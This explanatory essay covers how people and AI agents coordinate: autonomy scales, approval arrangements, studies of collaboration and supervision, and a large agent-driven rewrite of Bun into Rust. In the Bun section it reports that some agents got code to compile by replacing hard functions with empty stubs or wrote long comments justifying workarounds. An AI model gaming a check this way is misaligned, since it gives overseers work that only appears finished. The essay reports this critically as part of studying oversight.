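Nobody has yet shown that these charts lead to better systems. Lundberg and Johansson had not used theirs in a complete design project or measured how much work it takes, and Nylin and colleagues worked from a scripted scenario without testing it on controllers. Designers are also still learning what controllers want from such a machine. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out to derive those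 requirements from how controllers actually work.

### Is this still dividing up the tasks?

Matthew Johnson and the other critics of levels object that an adaptive machine still divides the work, even if the division changes during the job. The machine may take over managing the fuel tanks from the pilot and later hand the task back, but at any moment the task belongs to one of them. The substitution myth applies to each of these handovers, because when the machine takes over the tanks, the pilot loses what they were learning by managing them. Changing the division during the job also means that someone has to work out which task to move, when and for how long, and the machine needs to know a lot about the pilot to do this well.

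The objection is strong against machines that impose a change. In the pilots' experiment, understanding suffered most when the machine moved tasks without asking, even though the tasks and the reasons for moving them were the same. The objection is much weaker against the other methods, which let people and machines negotiate or act together, as the critics ask. A mixed-initiative machine can question a plan without taking it over, and an operator who calls a play can change one detail and leave the rest. In shared control, both parties steer throughout, so there is no assignment to change.

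The critics' method also has to deal with timing. An interdependence table may show that a person could help a robot judge an obstacle, but the robot still has to recognise when to ask. LookOut's calculation and the air traffic machine's search for a free moment address this problem. The table can also help a designer of adaptive automation see what the pilot would lose when the machine takes over the fuel tanks. The machine could then keep displaying the fuel levels, so that the pilot already has some idea of them when the task comes back.

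## How do people and AI agents coordinate on long computer tasks?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a task by using other software. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a test, then reads the result and chooses the next. It stops when it judges that it has finished or when it needs something from the person who gave it the task. A task can take hours, so the person has to decide how much to settle in advance and how closely to follow the work as it happens.

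Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan, which the programmer edits and approves. The programmer watches some of the work, interrupts if the agent starts changing the wrong part of the code, and reviews the result before customers use it. Research with an agent works in much the same way, with sources and a draft instead of code.

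### Approval, veto and report

For any single action, these arrangements correspond roughly to levels on the classic ten-level scale.

| Arrangement | Nearest level | What the programmer has to do | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each step | 5 | be there throughout, and judge every action | the action, its purpose and what it could damage |
| A chance to veto | 6 | notice the proposal and judge it in time | the same, early enough for the programmer to stop it |
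| Open work that the programmer can interrupt | 7 | keep an eye on the work and recognise a wrong turn | what it is doing now and will do next |
| A report afterwards | 7 | check finished work without having seen it done | what it changed, tested, assumed and left undone |
| A log | 8 | know when to look | a record that is easy to search |

Interrupting an agent gives a person less control than vetoing its actions. Many actions take only a second or two, so an interruption usually stops only the ones that come next. That is enough if the agent is editing the wrong file, but not if it has just deleted the payment records.

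Approving every action an agent takes requires a lot of attention. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four instructions, each followed by around ten actions. If the programmer needs 15 seconds to judge an action, approving all 40 takes ten minutes. The agent also has to wait whenever the programmer is away. After dozens of harmless requests, the programmer may stop reading them.

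A designer can require the user's approval only for actions that are hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system for web tasks that always requires approval to upload a file and never to scroll a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether approval is needed. This works because whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who authorised it, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

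Such approvals could be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, the programmer would have to approve about one action every three sessions. But the estimate relies on a language model's classification of actions from many kinds of work, and a designer who uses a similar classifier must also consider the few dangerous actions it misses.

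### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what the user still has to do. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | helps when asked, or makes suggestions | directs all the work |
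| 2 | Collaborator | shares the planning and the work | edits the plan, or takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | leads, and asks for advice and preferences | answers, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | supplies a password, or says yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | does everything | reads a log, and can switch the agent off |

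In one example, agents at five levels of automation use the same model and tools to handle the same request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. When a level 2 agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get it. A level 4 agent may ask for a password but otherwise leaves the article out. Before writing, a level 3 agent might ask what the user needs from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

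This scale avoids some of the faults that Johnson and colleagues found in older ones. It separates autonomy from ability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user at every step. It also separates autonomy from the range of tasks an agent's tools allow, since a program that can only calculate may run unsupervised all day. It covers more teamwork than the ten-level list because each level specifies what the agent asks and how the user can respond.

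But a single level still has to describe a whole job, even though a person's role can differ between planning the work and carrying it out. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a language model list the main decisions and who made them. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A user who matched these averages would be a collaborator on the plan but closer to an approver of the code. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed the same problem by giving each stage of a task its own level.

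The order of the levels is also open to doubt. In one of Feng and colleagues' own examples, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent needs approval to do so, but the risks are similar if approval takes only one click. The order matters because people have begun to use the levels to assess risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Under that rule, an agent confined to a test environment could face stricter controls than one whose user approves real payments without reading them.

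Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level by running it without a user, then adding approvals, consultation and closer collaboration until it succeeds often enough. An agent that completes 85 percent of tasks alone and 95 percent with approvals would be at level 5 if the required success rate were 80 percent, but at level 4 if it were 90 percent. The test also measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on the agent's ability, a factor the scale was supposed to exclude.

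The level names can also confuse people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues reverse the two because their labels describe the user, while Morris's describe the AI.

### Sharing a workspace

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether involving the user improves the work, which no scale can show. The 99 participants had relevant expertise or a practical need for the results. In each of 150 sessions, one participant worked with an agent based on GPT-4o to plan a trip, write the survey of earlier research for a paper, or analyse a table of data. Both could edit a shared document and send messages at any time. The agent got a notification whenever the person changed something, and then chose whether to act, send a message or wait.

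When people compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had produced from the same initial request, they preferred the joint result for 86 percent of the trips, 74 percent of the data analyses and 66 percent of the surveys. These margins are wide, but the autonomous agent never learned anything the person thought of later, people may favour work they helped to shape, and the comparison doesn't account for the time they spent. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether people gained from having one.

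Coordination was often poor. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions, such as an agent working without telling the person what it was doing. In 40 percent, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered. People made up for these failures and finished every session. When a language model played the user, many teams reached the 30-step limit before finishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99 percent of its travel plans when working alone but only 68 percent as a basic collaborator. Having it first choose between acting, messaging and waiting raised this to 94 percent, but the same change didn't help any of the other three models finish more travel plans.

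People were happiest with the data analysis (4.06 out of 5), where the agent wrote the code and they thought of new questions. They were least happy with the research surveys (3.06), because they often had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to instruct the agent step by step.

Shao and colleagues also tested a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns, with 20 professionals planning trips and 20 analyzing data. The agent was the same, but 70 percent preferred the version without turns. Average satisfaction was also higher without turns, at 3.95 against 3.55 for trip planning and 4.25 against 3.55 for data analysis, although the quality of the work hardly differed. The groups were small, but the result supports Johnson and colleagues' complaint that levels of automation encourage designers to treat simultaneous work as a sequence.

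The 12 people who tried Microsoft's system wanted a similar freedom. *Magentic-UI* had them run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Many added their own preferences to the agent's plan, and ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four wanted a third option when the agent asked them to approve or reject an action. IHMC had added such options to the last version of its hose script.

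The same paper reports that agents solved 30.3 percent of 162 research puzzles alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user, although they asked for help in only 10 percent of the puzzles. This is weaker evidence for the value of occasional help than it appears, because the simulated user had a person's written plan for solving each puzzle, which real users seldom have. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the puzzles, when the agents had none, and this alone could account for most of the 21.6-point gain.

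### Talking someone through a repair

Some tasks can't be done without the user, however capable the agent. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer's phone has lost its data connection. The agent can change the account, for instance by allowing roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks at the end whether the phone works.

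GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the 114 tasks. When it could operate the phone itself and had a written summary of the problem, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher. For another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. Many of the failures therefore came from having to get information from the customer and guide them through the steps.

Newer models have almost eliminated those failures. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9 percent. These scores are good evidence that better models coordinate better, though not that they need less coordination, because the customer still has to operate the phone.

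Real customers may be harder to guide than simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in such tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulator with real people on 165 tasks from the original version of the test, keeping the agent and scoring the same, to measure the difference.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds phone calls to the company's earlier tests. The best systems of three voice providers completed between 31 and 51 percent of the tasks when the line was clear and the caller didn't interrupt, and between 26 and 38 percent with noise, accents and interruptions. An agent that misheard one letter of a name or code could fail the identity check and get no further. Newer voice systems may do better, as newer text models did, but a high score with patient customers who type doesn't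 guarantee a high score when callers are impatient and the line is bad.

### How supervision changes with practice

Anthropic studied how people chose to supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, during 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, and it advises regulators not to require approval of every action.

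The conclusion is plausible, but the records don't show who was watching. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions would rise as people stopped approving each action, even if they watched no more closely than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And the 9 percent figure is a rate of interruptions, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed in the other 91 percent.

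Stopping to ask questions is an important part of how agents coordinate with people. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | to add missing context or correct it | 32% |
| to get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | it was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
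| to clarify a vague request | 13% | they had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| to get a password or other access | 12% | they wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| to get approval | 11% | to change what they were asking for | 5% |

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons into these groups, and it can't tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

The user's knowledge of the task's subject also seems to matter. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic rated users on this knowledge, so an accountant who knew which rules a program had to enforce counted as an expert even without knowing the programming language. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of novices' sessions and about 30 percent of sessions by people of intermediate skill or better.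 However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated users as more expert when the work happened to go well.

### Is the combination better than either alone?

Before agents became common, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI. There are two ways to measure the benefit:

augmentation = result together − result of the person alone

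synergy = result together − the better of the person alone and the AI alone

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent of the time with AI, so augmentation was 14 percentage points. But the AI alone was more accurate than people and AI together, so synergy was negative.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, across 106 experiments, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combinations had losses on decision tasks and gains on content creation. They outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

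Most of that AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the comparison for generative AI, using agents to find new studies and update the averages. Its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, but the pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone, but still worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The averages are a reason not to have people overrule an AI on steps that it does better. They are less informative about long tasks, in which the person may be better at choosing the aim and the agent at writing the code. *AutoAnalysis* therefore calls for research on dividing tasks according to strengths, which was the purpose of the Fitts list in 1951. The AI can hardly do some tasks alone. For example, it can't plan the trip somebody wants if it never asks where they want to go.

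### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job than any of these experiments. Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had up to 64 Claude agents at a time translate the whole program into Rust, which took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computing. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that the company had not yet released.

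Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner specified that they would translate everything at once and keep the new code as close to the old as possible. A three-hour discussion with Claude produced a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

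Checking was harder, because one person couldn't have read the million or so new lines in time. At 1,000 lines an hour, that would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Instead, two other agents reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. They saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning is an exception to the usual advice about common ground, made because reviewers who share an author's assumptions may also share the author's mistakes. In one case, the reviewers caught code that looked plausible and compiled but would have freed the same piece of memory twice.

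The most important check was Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they also worked on the new version. Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the original and made sure the tests were running and nothing was skipping them.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code. About two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same copy of the project began to disrupt each other's unfinished changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later divided the agents among four copies. When the goal was to get the code to compile, some agents did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. When the tests began to exhaust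 the computer's memory and disk, instructions weren't enough, so Sumner had the operating system impose limits.

The new version passed every test on six platforms. Claude Code has used it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent put in a temporary number and left a clear comment that a later phase should replace it, but nothing in the process ensured that this would happen, and no later phase did it. The temporary number cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

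Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. This is one engineer's account of a success, and nobody repeated the job with less supervision to find out which precautions mattered. But it does show that most of the engineer's effort went into the rules, the checks and the agents' way of working.

### Do better models make coordination unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that coordination is a temporary need. Newer models guide a simulated customer almost perfectly. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The meta-analyses suggest that involving a person can make the result worse once the AI is better than the person.

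Besides correcting an agent's mistakes, people supply passwords, preferences and permission to spend money, which the agent can't obtain by being more skilful. With better models, people would probably interrupt less often to correct an error or stop a stuck agent. Better models could also choose between approaches by themselves more often, though not when the choice depends on what the user wants.

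Better models also tempt people to check less often. The average amount of wasted work is

chance of a wrong turn × work done before someone notices

Misunderstandings can waste more time with a better model if the programmer checks its work less often. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding the job and the programmer checks after 30 minutes, misunderstandings waste an average of three minutes per job. If a better model halves the chance but the programmer waits four hours to check, the average rises to 12 minutes. Claude Code's longest runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds.

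Automatic checks help because they find mistakes without waiting for a person. Bun was close to an ideal case, since the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests could detect most departures from it. The tests still missed some, such as an instruction that worked in the debug version, which programmers use to find faults, but disappeared from the version for ordinary users. On tasks like this, better models can take over most of the work between checks, and the person shifts to judging whether the checks cover what matters.

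Nobody can write such checks in advance for a goal that the user is still working out. Someone planning a trip may discover from the first draft that they would rather stay in one city, and a researcher may see how to organise a survey only after reading what the agent found. A better model can produce the draft sooner and ask better questions, but the user still has to react to the draft. The user's need to work out the goal this way probably explains part of the benefit of collaboration in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and that part would remain even if the agent never made a mistake.

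Many jobs include both work that a program can check and decisions that a person has to make. Sumner began the Bun rewrite as a week-long trial and decided to adopt it only after seeing how much of the test suite passed and how closely the new code matched the old. The test results informed his decision, but he still had to use his own judgment. In the online shop, a program can check whether the new code still charges anyone twice. The programmer has to decide whether to refund past customers automatically or write to them first, and that question may not come up until the agent has counted them. The programmer can leave the agent alone while it fixes the fault, but should see the list of customers before it sends anyone money.
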